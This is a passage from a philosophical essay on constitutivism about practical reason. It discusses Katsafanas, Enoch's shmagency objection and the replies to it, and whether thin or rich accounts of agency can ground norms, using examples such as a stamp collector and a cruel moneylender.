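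This aim builds a form of reflective endorsement into action. It is stricter than Frankfurt's test, because being at peace with a motive you have misunderstood isn't enough. But Katsafanas admits that the aim has very little content by itself, since it leaves open why the agent approves. Victor, for example, knows what moves him and approves of it.

### What a drive is after

The other aim is to meet resistance and overcome it. Katsafanas takes this from Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that drives lie behind what we do. A desire for a cup of coffee ends when you have drunk it. A drive aims at a characteristic kind of activity, and its objects are just occasions for that activity. The aggressive drive aims at aggressive activity, so almost any opponent will do. Beating one opponent doesn't satisfy the drive for good, because it disposes a person towards the activity itself.

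Katsafanas argues that people moved by drives keep looking for new objects, and thereby for new resistances. Every action aims both at its particular goal and at overcoming some difficulty on the way. He says that in his own work he aims both to write a chapter and to write it in a way that creates difficulties for him to overcome. Nietzsche called this feature of our aims the will to power. By the principle that aims give reasons, everyone has some reason to do things that offer resistance.

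Looking for new objects sometimes means looking for new resistances, but not always. People who like crosswords don't want the answers already filled in, but someone with a sweet tooth keeps looking for sweets and is happy to find them within reach. Katsafanas could reply that a drive needs something to work on, and that whatever it works on resists to some degree. This shows that the person with the sweet tooth will meet resistance, but not that they seek it.

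### The collector is offered an easy life

Suppose Katsafanas is right about both aims, and the collector comes to think that effort is bad. She now values a life in which she gets everything she wants without effort. A rich admirer offers to buy every stamp he can find and have them delivered to her, already sorted and mounted, and by her new value she should accept.

The aim of overcoming resistance counts against accepting, because she would have nothing left to track down or to outbid others for. She can't remove the conflict by giving up that aim, since on this theory she has it whenever she acts. Katsafanas then uses the aim of agential activity to argue that she can't simply deplore the aim of overcoming resistance either. Whatever she does, her approval of it is supposed to survive learning what moved her. She would learn that a desire for difficulty was among her motives, even when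 she was arranging to avoid difficulty. If she thinks that desire is bad, the discovery threatens her approval of everything she does. She can, however, relieve the conflict by giving up her new value.

This is internal criticism of a value, and it doesn't depend on her having any other final end. The aim of overcoming resistance even supports her stamp collecting, since collecting involves rivals, forgeries and years of searching. That aim counts only against getting the stamps too easily, which she would gladly do if she just wants to own as many as possible.

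The argument has a gap, though, because the collector can disapprove of a motive and still approve of what she did. A man who gives blood partly to impress his girlfriend may be embarrassed by that motive and still be glad he gave blood. Katsafanas compares someone who deplores a constitutive aim to a religious ascetic fighting desires he can't get rid of, though he points out that the ascetic's desires, unlike a constitutive aim, aren't present in every action. But stable approval of an action requires only that the motive not undermine that approval, not that the agent approve of the motive too. The collector could put up with her taste for difficulty as she puts up with her need for sleep. That would be easy if she merely saw nothing good in effort, but awkward if she thought effort was bad.

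Victor also passes this test. He satisfies both of Katsafanas's aims if he approves of his cruelty with full knowledge of where it comes from and prefers debtors who resist.

### Taking a nap

Resting seems to be an action that doesn't aim at resistance. After a long auction, the collector draws the curtains, lies down and closes her eyes. If a neighbour starts drilling, she may manage to sleep despite the noise, but she would have preferred silence.

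If the collector isn't seeking resistance at all when she lies down for her nap, then either lying down isn't an action or the aim isn't present in every action. The need to rest before later challenges may justify the nap, but Katsafanas holds that every action has the aim while the agent is performing it. He could also reply that the reasons this aim provides may be weak, since he allows that nothing yet shows them to be weightier than others. But that only answers the complaint that the theory makes napping wrong. Katsafanas does say that people escape the aims of action by going to sleep, because they stop acting. But the collector draws the curtains and lies down on purpose before she falls asleep.

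A more promising reply is that resting is rarely as passive as it looks. The collector may have to stop herself from going over the bids she lost, and people who can't relax often treat relaxing as a task. This is true of some naps, but sometimes people simply lie down because they are tired.

Katsafanas could restrict the claim to actions that come from drives, and say that a tired person's nap doesn't come from one. The aim would then apply to much of what people do, but a critic would have to show that an end depended on a drive before using the aim to criticise that end. The restriction would also show how much the argument relies on human psychology. Katsafanas describes the role of drives as a fact about human motivation, so an agent with desires but no drives could act without seeking resistance.

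## Whether the standards of agency bind the agent

Suppose the collector accepts Katsafanas's whole theory and agrees that letting the rich admirer fill her albums would fall short of the aim of action. She can still ask why she should mind doing badly at action, since she does badly at tennis too and has never thought that a reason to practise.

She could give Korsgaard or Velleman the same answer, since it makes no difference to her which standard a philosopher says action has. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch turned this kind of indifference into an objection to every form of constitutivism. He granted, for the sake of argument, that agency has a constitutive standard and that norms follow from it, but denied that this alone would give anyone a reason to do anything.

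### Why be an agent?

Enoch starts from an analogy with games. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, gives the example of a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Her best chess move may be to advance the rook, but she ought to get out of the building. The rules of chess determine which move is best for someone who has a reason to play, but not whether she has such a reason. Enoch thinks that the standards of agency likewise can't determine whether someone has a reason to be an agent.

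1. Suppose that some standard is constitutive of agency, so that everyone who acts is under it.
2. A constitutive standard gives you a reason to meet it only if you have a reason to take part in the activity it belongs to.
3. So the standard of agency gives you a reason only if you have a reason to be an agent.
4. That further reason can't come from the standard of agency, which gives no reasons until the further reason is in place.
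5. So at least one reason comes from somewhere else, and constitutivism can't be the whole story about reasons.

Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, a being very much like an agent but without whatever feature is constitutive of agency. If Korsgaard is right that agents constitute themselves by acting, the shmagent doesn't constitute itself and performs "shmactions" instead of actions. It says, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and asks why it should be an agent.

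Already playing a game doesn't seem to give you a reason to follow its rules, even if you can't stop. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, imagines making up a game of stealing food from children, with rules that define good play, and then finding that one can't stop playing. The rules still don't seem to give anyone a reason to steal.

Enoch is a moral realist who thinks that reasons come from somewhere other than agency. If his objection works against agency, it works against every constitutive standard. A constitutivist might try to derive norms from some larger activity that includes both being an agent and being a shmagent. But Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that one could imagine a being indifferent to that activity as well, and so on without end.

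### Nowhere else to stand

Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess in two respects. First, it has the widest jurisdiction of any activity. Playing chess, haggling and steaming stamps off envelopes are all ways of acting. Getting up from the chessboard is also a way of acting, though it isn't a chess move. Second, someone can exercise agency without taking part in any other activity. If the collector suspended all her projects to reconsider her whole life, she would still be acting.

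Ferrero also describes agency as closed under reflection. You can stop playing chess, ask whether it is worth your time, and answer by standards that have nothing to do with chess. But asking whether to be an agent involves seeking and weighing reasons to do something, which Ferrero thinks only an agent does. Whatever is constitutive of agency therefore continues to operate in you while you ask.

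If the shmagent wants a reason, and would reject a bad one, it is already an agent. If it is indifferent to reasons, it isn't asking for one, and its words are no more a challenge than the same words from a trained parrot. Ferrero also compares Enoch's description of the shmagent to a joke that explains the telegraph as a very long dog and the radio as the same thing without the dog. He wonders why anyone would expect a being without the constitutive features of agency to resemble an agent closely.

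Enoch's fallback argument is that someone who can't leave the game of agency can still play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". For example, someone with a gun to her head can move chess pieces without trying to win. Ferrero answers that she is only pretending to play chess, and that pretending is itself something people do intentionally, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

Paakkunainen doubts that only agents can ask whether agents have reason to be agents, since a being that could think but never acted might take a philosophical interest in the question. This seems possible, but the collector is looking for a reason to do something herself, and such a being wouldn't be. She can't decline to be an agent the way she declines to play chess, because declining is something agents do.

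### Leaving on purpose

People do stop being agents, though. They fall asleep or faint, and some take sleeping pills or kill themselves. Ferrero doesn't deny this, but he argues that someone considering suicide is asking whether she has a good enough reason to end her life, so she hasn't set the standards of agency aside. If she acted on her decision, they would apply to her until she died. The shmagent, by contrast, claims not to care about them at all.

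Silverstein thinks agency is too easy to escape to be called "inescapable". He has to do something in his office, such as stand up, before he can leave it, but, he says, "My office is not Alcatraz." Questions about suspending or ending one's agency are also familiar, such as whether to have a general or a local anaesthetic, whether to stop at the third martini, or whether a soldier should throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades.

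Enoch suggested that a constitutive standard would undermine itself if it ever favoured leaving agency. Silverstein disagrees. Suppose that action aimed at pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too keenly often get less of it, so by that standard they would sometimes do better to stop pursuing anything for a while. That wouldn't discredit the standard. (A captain can order everyone off a sinking ship, and the order isn't void because it takes the crew out of his command.)

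Because agency is closed under reflection, anyone who assesses it has to use its own standards. As Ferrero notes, it doesn't follow that agency is *stable* under reflection, meaning that the assessment would come out in its favour. Similarly, a court might have the sole right to hear complaints against itself and still find against itself.

He denies that the procedure is viciously circular. The rules of chess determine what counts as a legal move whether or not anyone has a reason to play, and the standards of practical reasoning likewise determine what counts as a good answer to a practical question. When the collector asks whether to go on being an agent, she relies on those standards to answer but isn't trying to prove that they are the right ones.

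Ferrero finds something peculiar about an unfavourable verdict. Suppose the collector discovered that she had no reason whatever to be an agent. This would be stranger than having a reason to die, since people with a reason to die may still have reasons to act until they do. She would have to stop responding to reasons at once. But if she stopped because of her discovery, she would be responding to a reason, and so still acting as an agent. Ferrero thinks this casts some doubt on whether it makes sense to ask agents to justify being agents at all. However, it may show only that nobody could obey the verdict, and the verdict could still be true.

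### "You can't help it" and "you should"

Enoch replied to his critics in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011). His central point, quoted in Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), is that you can't infer that you should do something from the fact that you inescapably do it, any more than from the fact that you happen to do it. His example is a grudging patriot, who thinks patriotism morally unjustified but can't help caring about his country's flag, anthem and tennis team. If someone tells him that he does care, he can agree and still think that he shouldn't.

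If anything, inescapability tends to make it pointless to talk about what you should do. Silverstein mentions someone who is falling from a great height and can't stop, and nobody would ask whether she should be falling.

Leffler defends Ferrero by arguing that Ferrero used inescapability only to show that agents have no position outside agency from which to ask their question, and that constitutivists can say the "should" comes from something else. That is fair, but they still have to explain the "should".

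Enoch also thought that his critics were arguing with the wrong opponent. We can't dismiss a reason for doubting constitutivism by showing that a shmagent couldn't consistently put it forward. Enoch imagined a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, everyone else who writes papers still has a problem. Paakkunainen adds that the argument would have the same force even if it had formed by chance in the sand.

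Ferrero had already conceded part of this. His argument disarms the shmagent without refuting it, and he compares it to the arguments against scepticism that Barry Stroud criticised in 1968. Those arguments were meant to show that some belief is true because we couldn't think without it, but at most they showed that we can't help holding it. Ferrero thinks even this modest result is worth having. If agents can't coherently reject the standards of agency while reasoning properly, a critic of those standards has to find an actual inconsistency in what agents are committed to.

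The collector hasn't found one. But she doesn't deny that she is an agent. She still wants to know why falling short as an agent should bother her, and Ferrero's argument doesn't explain why it should.

### Letting the aim do the work

Katsafanas can accept what Enoch says about inescapability, because he doesn't derive the "should" from it. He holds that aims generate reasons, so wanting coffee gives you some reason to go to the kitchen, and you don't first need a reason to be a coffee drinker. The aim of action generates reasons in the same way. Inescapability only explains why nobody can escape those reasons by giving up the aim.

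This denies step 2 of Enoch's argument, for games as well as for agency. Someone who is really trying to checkmate her opponent has some reason to advance the rook, though a collapsing building gives her a much better reason to leave. But it also implies that anyone caught up in the food-stealing game has some reason to steal. Katsafanas could say the reason is very weak, but many people would deny that it exists. Philosophers adopted the either-or reading of the instrumental principle to avoid results like this, but it doesn't help here because the player can't give up the aim.

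Paakkunainen worries instead that if every aim generates reasons, many of our reasons will have nothing to do with the aim of action. The collector's love of stamps gives her reasons in the same way, and nothing so far shows that these are weaker than those the aim of action generates. The principle that aims generate reasons is also itself a normative claim. Unless it too comes from the nature of agency, constitutivists who rely on it have given up on explaining all reasons that way.

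A critic of the collector can accept that, since he doesn't need to explain where all reasons come from. He can point out that whenever she bids, she treats one of her aims as giving her a reason, and that she didn't choose to love stamps any more than she chose to be an agent. She has a decent answer, the same as the grudging patriot's. She approves of loving stamps but not of this other aim, if she has it.

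### Reasons only for things that reason

Velleman tried to show that "Why be an agent?" makes sense only if the standards of agency supply the answer. "How does one win?" is incomplete until you say which game you mean, and then the rules of that game settle it. He thinks a question about what to choose similarly arises within the activity of choosing, so the standards of agency settle it. Paakkunainen objects that this assumes what Velleman needs to prove. Suppose a chess player has made a foolish bet and will lose her home unless she loses the game. Because the rules settle only how to win, they don't settle which moves she should make.

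Silverstein relies instead on the claim that only things that can act for reasons have reasons to act. If the collector asks whether she should remain an agent, she is asking an ordinary question about what to do, like the one about the anaesthetic, and he thinks the standard of agency answers it. But he thinks it is unintelligible to ask whether something that isn't an agent should become one. On his view, a sleeper has no reason to wake up, since she can't wake up for a reason. Squirrels do nothing for reasons on Korsgaard's and Velleman's theories, so they have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for shmaction. Silverstein replies that one could as easily say that rocks perform "ractions", and this wouldn't raise any urgent questions about what rocks should do.

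Silverstein concludes that agency needs no justification, even from itself. Its standard has authority because of what reasons are. On his view, to be a reason for action just is to bear in the right way on the constitutive aim. He reports that Enoch allowed, at the end of his 2011 paper, that constitutivists might be able to explain the standard's authority this way. If they can, the shmagency objection has no force against them.

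The argument then depends on that account of what reasons are. Paakkunainen points out that an agent who asks whether to remain an agent might have to look beyond the standards of agency for the answer, just as the player with the bet had to look beyond chess. Silverstein can rule this out only by insisting on his account, which a realist like Enoch will reject. The dispute is now an older one about whether facts about agents can explain facts about reasons, and it no longer depends on the shmagent.

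### Does anyone need a reason to be an agent?

Paakkunainen argues that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. If such a reason came from outside agency, they couldn't use it, as Enoch said. If it came from the constitutive features of agency, it would be one more reason of the kind they were already trying to explain, and it wouldn't help them explain the others. Even if there is no reason to be an agent, people's reasons to keep promises or see a dentist may still come from the nature of agency, just as things can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, without another red thing making them red.

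This also denies step 2, at least for agency. Enoch supports that step by pointing to games, and Paakkunainen finds it plausible that the rules of a game don't by themselves give anyone a reason. But constitutivists claim only that the standards of agency give reasons, not that all constitutive standards do. They have to explain why agency differs, whether or not anyone mentions shmagents.

Paakkunainen sketches how the explanation might go. Reasons are the considerations that someone takes into account when she deliberates well. If deliberating well turned out to be the same as deliberating well *as an agent*, the standard of agency would determine what reasons people have. But deliberating well in a particular capacity usually differs from deliberating well. A good jewel thief may think a lot about alarms and not at all about the owner's feelings, and few people would call that good deliberation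 without qualification. To show that agency is an exception, constitutivists could work out on independent grounds what it is to deliberate well as an agent, and then compare the results with our firmest judgements about what people have reason to do. A close match would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

That seems a fair test, but existing theories may not pass it. Victor, the moneylender who enjoys frightening his debtors, can satisfy both Velleman's aim and Katsafanas's. Most people would say he has decisive reason to leave his debtors alone. If they are right, he can meet both theories' standards for deliberating well as an agent and still deliberate badly. The test also relies on judgements about reasons, and Victor may not share those judgements. So even a theory that passed it might give a critic nothing new to say to him.

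### Martians and Tuesdays

In *Why Be an Agent?* (2012), Evan Tiffany argued that the objection succeeds against some accounts of agency but not others. You can't step outside agency if being an agent just means something like acting for reasons. But agency as Korsgaard describes it includes a commitment to the categorical imperative. You may be able to step outside that kind of agency, and then you can ask why you should be that kind of agent. Leffler thinks this begs the question, since constitutivists like Korsgaard can say that the only relevant kind of agency includes the commitment from the start.

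Leffler therefore grants Korsgaard her account of agency and imagines beings who have never fitted it. His Martians do things because of their beliefs and desires, without willing any principle as a law. His Saturnians have "besires", single mental states that both represent the world and motivate their behaviour. Both are intelligent, weigh up facts for and against what they might do, and can explain themselves when asked. They aren't agents on Korsgaard's account, but they seem to have reasons, and they can ask whether to become agents without contradicting themselves, because they have never been agents. If they do have reasons, Korsgaard's theory explains at most some reasons, and Leffler takes this as evidence that it doesn't explain ours correctly either.

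The point about parrots doesn't answer the objection about the Martians, who obviously mean what they say. But Ferrero can give another reply, because he distinguishes the general *concept* of agency, which involves such things as choosing between alternatives, from rival *conceptions* of it, such as Korsgaard's and Velleman's. A being that chooses, deliberates and asks for reasons falls under the concept. If it does all this without constituting itself, Korsgaard's conception is wrong and constitutivists should look for a better one. Silverstein similarly says that disputes over which creatures act for reasons belong to the philosophy of action, and that Enoch had promised to set those disputes aside.

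This saves constitutivism as a strategy but leaves each version open to the Martian objection. It also gives the collector a better reply than her shrug. She can say that nothing in her bidding rules out her being a Martian, so a critic who says she is committed to the categorical imperative has to find something in her that a Martian lacks.

Other philosophers would answer "Why be an agent?" by saying that agency is valuable. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, replies that the same value may favour something very like agency just as much. Suppose that people who follow the categorical imperative make the world happier, but that the imperative forbids lying even to a murderer who asks where your friend is. If the murderer comes every Tuesday, a being who follows the imperative on every day except Tuesday will do more good than one who always follows it. On Korsgaard's account,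 that being is a shmagent, not an agent.

In his earlier paper, Leffler raised a similar problem for Smith, who ties the collector's reasons to the desires of her ideal counterpart. He asked why she should listen to a perfect agent when a slightly imperfect one might do, just as a knife doesn't have to be perfectly sharp to cut bread.

The 2024 paper extends the objection to the instrumental principle. Its example is beings who take the means to their ends except at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. They would be hard to tell from us, and it would be hard to name a value that always favours being like us. If this is a problem, Humeans share it, since Street also treats the instrumental principle as constitutive of valuing. She could say that these beings briefly stop valuing their ends at those times, and it isn't obvious that she needs to say more.

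### Being under a standard and having a reason

The standard of agency can apply to the collector without giving her a reason to meet it. Leffler illustrates the difference with Philippa Foot's view of etiquette. A guest who eats soup with his fingers is rude even if manners bore him. Foot accepted that the rules apply to such people regardless of what they want, but denied that the rules alone give them a reason to comply.

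Ferrero's argument helps to show that the standard applies. If agency has a constitutive standard, the collector is subject to it whenever she acts, even if she loses interest or calls herself something else. The same could be said of the rules of etiquette, but not of the rules of chess.

If Silverstein or Smith is right about what reasons are, she also has a reason, however she feels about it. But a critic who told her so couldn't point to anything she cares about that she was neglecting.

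Velleman's comparison with belief suggests how he might do better. Suppose someone is holding a stamp up to a lamp to find out whether it is a forgery. If she noticed that the watermark was wrong and asked why that should matter to her, we would think she had lost track of what she was doing. The watermark matters because she is trying to find out whether the stamp is genuine, and she doesn't first need a reason to be a believer.

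A critic who appeals to the aim of action needs the same to be true of her. She must really be pursuing that aim when she bids, and she must not regard it as the patriot regards his flag. If both conditions hold, the critic can answer "Why should I mind?" by pointing to something she is already trying to do, without mentioning shmagents. If either fails, he can still call her a shmagent, but she won't mind how he classifies her.

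## How much a minimal account of agency can yield

A critic can describe action so thinly that anyone who does anything, including the collector, must have its aim. Suppose that to act is just to move in pursuit of a goal. The collector does that whenever she bids, but the only standard that follows is that she should reach her goals, and her goal is to own stamps. If the critic says instead that to act is to move in pursuit of a goal with due concern for other people, much of what she does falls short. But she can answer that she has never tried to "act" in that sense and gets along well without it.

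Every constitutivist faces some version of this dilemma. If an account of action assumes little enough to cover every agent, it seems to give no grounds for condemning any end. Adding enough to condemn some ends seems to leave some agents out.

### Two definitions of driving

Katsafanas uses driving to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose we say that the constitutive aim of driving is to operate a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws. It follows easily that every driver has reason to stop at red lights and signal when changing lanes, but only because we put the traffic laws into the definition. The definition is also wrong, since someone who races through a red light is still driving. A better definition of driving, as operating a vehicle, covers every driver, but it doesn't follow from it that drivers have reason to stop at red lights.

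He concludes that the more content a constitutivist puts into her initial account of action, the less interesting her results will be. It would be astonishing if she could start from goal-directed movement and show that everyone has reason to help others. But if she has to start from the idea that action is movement governed by the categorical imperative, most of her work will be defending that idea.

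A rich account of action could still be true. Chemists discovered that water has a structure nobody would have thought to include in its definition, and philosophers might discover something similar about action. But they need evidence that everything we would ordinarily call an action, including the collector's bids, has the proposed structure.

### A little self-understanding, or as much as possible

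A constitutivist has to defend an account of action and then derive norms from it. A thin account is easier to defend, but a rich one yields more norms. This tempts constitutivists to defend a thin account and then derive norms from a rich one. Katsafanas thinks that both Velleman and Korsgaard equivocate in this way.

Katsafanas finds it reasonable to suppose, as Velleman does, that agents want to know what they are doing. But Velleman also holds that the better of two reasons is the one that gives the agent a better grasp of what she is doing. That would be true only if she wanted as much self-understanding as possible, and the fact that she knows what she is doing is no evidence that she wants that much. When Brenda, the dealer who suddenly wants to be mayor, asks a stranger for a vote, she knows that she is asking for a vote. Her campaign falls short only if she is also trying to understand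 why she wants the job.

Katsafanas finds a similar gap in Korsgaard's theory, which says that an action has to unify the agent to some extent and that a good action unifies her completely. Jeremy, the student who wanders from his desk to a bookshop to a bar, is unified enough for each of these moves to be his own action, but it doesn't follow that he is committed to being as unified as possible.

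Both philosophers leave room for bad action by saying that an action needs only a little self-understanding or unity, while a good action has a lot. They then have to explain why an agent who needs only a little is committed to having a lot. Katsafanas calls this the maximisation problem and considers it severe. He points out that people who want to know about quantum physics or the Second World War are often satisfied with a popular book. Someone could likewise be satisfied with a little self-knowledge, or even wish she had less.

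One can't reply that wanting something always gives you reason to want more of it. That is true of the collector and stamps, but not of a cook who wants salt in the soup. Velleman's comparison with belief doesn't help either. Someone trying to find out whether a stamp is a forgery won't be satisfied with half an answer, but people are often satisfied with partial self-understanding.

Katsafanas's own theory may have the same problem. He argued that the aim of overcoming resistance counts against letting a rich admirer supply all the collector's stamps. But she would still have some resistance to overcome, because she would have to open the parcels and find room for the albums. Katsafanas can reply that drives make people continually look for new resistances, so overcoming one isn't enough. But a parcel every morning would keep supplying small ones. To condemn the arrangement, he has to show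 that she is also committed to seeking greater resistance.

Smith (2013) begins with a much thinner account, on which an action is a movement that a belief and a desire produce together in the right way. He avoids the problem of degree by judging agents as one would judge toasters. A toaster doesn't have to want to be a good toaster for this kind of standard to apply to it. Davis (2016) quotes his view that a good agent has and exercises the relevant capacities "to a high degree". But the collector needs to know the world and realise her desires only well enough to get her stamps. A critic who demands more is holding her to a standard for agents that she may not be trying to meet.

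### Setiya's case against any standard from agency

Kieran Setiya thinks the problem goes deeper than a slide from "some" to "more". In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he argues against what he calls ethical rationalism, the view that we can derive standards for practical reasoning from the nature of practical thought, without relying on any view about good character. In *The Standards of Practical Reasoning* (2010), Silverstein sets out the argument roughly as follows.

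1. A thing can be good as a member of one kind and bad as a member of a wider kind. A good parent, for example, may be a bad person.
2. When the two standards differ, something about the narrower kind must explain why. In this case it is something about what parenthood is.
3. A disposition to reason in a certain way about what to do is a trait of character. So if good practical reasoning differs from good character, something distinctive about practical thought must explain the difference.
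4. (Contested.) Nothing about practical thought can explain it, because acting for a reason requires too little.
5. So to reason well about what to do is just to reason as a person of good character would.

The fourth step depends on Setiya's account of action. Many philosophers hold that people act only for the sake of what they see as good in some way, which would give practical thought a standard of its own. Setiya rejects this view because people sometimes knowingly pursue things they consider worthless. He also thinks the view fails to explain why people who act intentionally know what they are doing.

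Setiya thinks Velleman's appeal to a desire for self-understanding is superfluous, because we can explain our knowledge of our actions without it. His own explanation is simpler. Suppose you go for a walk because the weather is fine. You believe that you are walking for that reason, and this belief helps to cause you to walk. The fine weather is your reason in the sense that it explains your walk, whether or not you think it justifies the walk. If that is all that acting for a reason involves, it seems that we cannot derive from it which reasons you should act on.

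On Setiya's view, if a virtuous person would be moved by a hospital's need for money, that need is a reason for the collector to give, whatever she cares about. But criticising her for not giving would be external, because nothing in her own standpoint commits her to the standards of virtue. Setiya doesn't fully explain which traits are virtues, so we would need a theory of good character before we could say what is wrong with her life. He defends the same connection between practical reason and virtue in the later essays collected in *Practical Knowledge*.

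Silverstein gives what seems the best constitutivist answer. Setiya needs a belief that moves people to act, but most beliefs about our own behaviour don't move us. The collector may believe that she is blushing because she has just bid against a friend, but this belief doesn't make her blush. Setiya replies that the beliefs that move us are a special kind of state, an intention. Silverstein thinks this labels the beliefs without explaining why they move us. Velleman has an explanation, which is that they engage our desire to understand what we are doing. Silverstein adds that Velleman's theory may help with other puzzles, such as how several people can share one intention and why the future feels open to someone who is deciding what to do.

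Silverstein also points out that Setiya describes what happens while someone is acting, whereas constitutivists are interested in how people reason about what to do. Even if Setiya is right about the walk, deliberating about whether to take it might have standards of its own.

This answer gives us a reason to accept a richer account of action, and that reason doesn't depend on whether the account produces the moral conclusions we would like. But the problem of degree returns. A modest desire to know what you are doing, rather than a desire to understand yourself as fully as possible, would be enough to explain why believing that you are going for a walk helps get you out of the door. So Silverstein may have defended Velleman's aim but not the ranking of reasons that Velleman bases on it.

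### Duels and queues

Perhaps constitutivists should look for content in something more specific than agency in general. In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) argues that both Street and Korsgaard overlook influences on our reasoning that are neither values nor features of practical reason as such. One is having a body. If you want a sip of tea, the problem of how to drink it is the problem of how to bring your body into contact with it. You don't first consider teleporting the tea into your mouth and then reject the idea as impractical.

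Another influence is what social scientists call a schema, a set of shared concepts and habits that a person absorbs from her society. Walden compares schemas to grammar. Grammar shapes how you say things without determining what you say, and you can't change it just by deciding to.

His main example is Igor, who lives in a culture of honour. A man has just insulted him, and intuitively, Igor has a reason by his own lights to challenge the man to a duel. Street could derive this reason from the value Igor places on his honour if a challenge were a necessary means of preserving it, but strictly speaking, it isn't. Igor might find a clever way to humiliate the man instead, or persuade everyone that honour is really about respect for the law. Street's standards are so thin that they don't settle whether Igor has a reason to issue the challenge. We could fill the gap by attributing to Igor an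 attitude towards every far-fetched alternative, but he has probably never thought about most of them.

Walden fills it with the schema instead. Because of his upbringing, Igor doesn't treat the alternatives as serious options, and a challenge is the only remaining option that would keep his honour. Walden makes the same point about a queue. Suppose Igor wants tea but will be late for an appointment if he waits in line. He could push in and probably get away with it. But if he has absorbed the norm of queuing, pushing in isn't an option for him, so he really does have to choose between the tea and the appointment, even if he sees no value in queues and doesn't mind dirty looks.

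This approach provides much more specific content than the instrumental principle. People brought up in an ordinary moral community see taking someone's wallet as theft and usually don't consider doing it. They also treat keeping a promise as the default. Walden concludes that they have no reason to commit petty theft in such cases, whatever else they value. If the collector was brought up this way, she has no reason to slip a stamp up her sleeve when Brenda turns away.

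But Walden admits that professional burglars and faithless schemers can train themselves out of these habits, and that people can leave a moral community altogether. A strong enough desire can also make someone consider an option she would normally ignore. The collector might consider theft when she sees the one stamp she has always wanted lying unguarded. So the theory stops applying to people in the cases where a critic most needs it.

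The content also depends on the community. Cohen's Mafioso has presumably absorbed a schema too, which may give him a reason to shoot. Walden follows the philosopher Kurt Baier in distinguishing moralities from mere customs by whether a society subjects them to a certain kind of criticism. The Mafioso's code might not count as a morality by that test, but Igor's case suggests that a code can give people reasons without being a morality.

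It is also doubtful that failing to take an option seriously removes your reason to choose it. If a friend suggested the fiendishly clever trick, Igor might feel that he had overlooked a better way to save his honour. Walden would answer that agents share no single standard for what follows from someone's values. He compares schemas to the frameworks scientists work within. A set of observations is logically compatible with endless theories, and scientists choose among them partly by the methods and standards of their own tradition. But scientists can discover that their tradition has led them to ignore a better theory. Even if Walden is right, schemas mainly limit how the collector may pursue stamps, and give a critic few grounds for objecting to her wanting them above everything else.

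### A will that can refuse any desire

A recent Hegelian form of constitutivism also restricts which agents it applies to, but much less. Its defenders call the dilemma between thin and rich accounts of agency the "vagueness challenge". They respond that moral norms come from having a certain kind of will, rather than from agency in general.

An agent with a will of this kind can stand back from any of her desires, so she is not at the mercy of each impulse. She also has particular desires, without which she would have nothing to decide. She exercises her will by considering these desires and choosing which to act on, and on this view her freedom consists in doing so. Each of her actions expresses both her freedom and her understanding of it, and succeeds to the extent that this understanding is correct.

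This leaves out most animals. A cat that pesters a second person for another breakfast is acting, but it can't stand back and ask whether to follow its appetite, so we shouldn't call it immoral. The theory covers Leffler's Martians, who act on beliefs and desires without willing any principle as a law, if and only if they can step back from their desires. Young children are responsible only to a limited extent. But the theory does apply to burglars, schemers and people who have left their moral community, since nearly all of them can refuse a desire.

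The theory also has some content. Suppose the collector says that she has no choice about bidding, because that is what collectors do. A critic can point out that she is exercising her freedom while misunderstanding it, without saying anything about the value of stamps. This seems a fair internal criticism of *how* she holds her end. But she can meet it by considering whether to keep collecting and deciding to do so. Victor, who enjoys frightening his debtors, can do the same with his cruelty. The theory's defenders say that freedom provides a standard for judging action without prescribing one way of life, which may be why it applies to so many people and rules out so few ends. They could give the theory more content by arguing that a full understanding of freedom includes respect for other people's freedom. But they would then have to show that Victor is aiming at a *full* understanding,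 when he seems to need only enough to make his own choices.

### Flourishing as the aim of action

Aristotle offers a richer aim. Ventham (2025) says in *Agency as Normative Kind* that constitutivism is a form of Aristotelianism with a new vocabulary. Aristotle held that what makes something a good member of its kind depends on the kind's function, and that the human function is activity guided by reason. He also held that everything we do aims ultimately at *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. Ventham imagines being asked why he is making porridge. He wants fuel for a run, he runs to stay healthy, and he wants to be healthy so that he can keep doing things he values when he is older. Those things make him happy, and it would be odd to ask why he wants to be happy.

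The rest of the argument is that all action aims at flourishing, to flourish is to live virtuously, and to live virtuously is to act on a rational principle that organises what one does. So all action aims at following such a principle, and an action is good to the extent that it succeeds in following it.

Katsafanas rejected Aristotelian theories because someone could accept that human beings are a kind with its own standard and still ask why she should care about being a defective member of it. Ventham replies that this is very close to the shmagent's question, so constitutivists can't dismiss it when Enoch asks it and then use it against Aristotle. If the aim of action can give you reasons without your first needing a reason to act, the aim of flourishing can too. This seems right, as long as everyone does aim at flourishing.

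If the collector says that she buys stamps because they make her happy, she might mean only that she likes getting what she wants, and it doesn't follow that she aims at a life of virtue. An Aristotelian could answer that she is trying to live well and is mistaken about what that involves, like someone who wants to be healthy and takes a quack remedy. That would be a powerful internal criticism of her end, but it works only if she collects stamps partly in order to live well. Aristotle thought we choose even honour and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. The collector, however, wants stamps only for themselves, and would go on buying them even if she knew they were ruining her life.

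Ventham's conclusion is also less demanding than it sounds. The collector already follows a principle that organises everything she does, from her sleep to her friendships. To criticise her, an Aristotelian has to say more about what makes a principle rational, or which virtues human beings need. If friendship and generosity are among them, her life falls well short of those virtues, and so does Victor's. But this criticism relies on facts about human beings, and Martians who do best alone might not need friends. We could instead ask which virtues agents need, so that the account also covers Martians, but then it might have to leave out friendship.

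It seems too strong to say that constitutivism collapses into Aristotelianism. Velleman and Korsgaard follow Aristotle in looking for a standard in the nature of what an agent is doing. But Korsgaard wants a standard that holds for rational agents of any species, and an account of human flourishing can't provide one by itself.

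## Whether a fully coherent agent could hold cruel or bizarre ends

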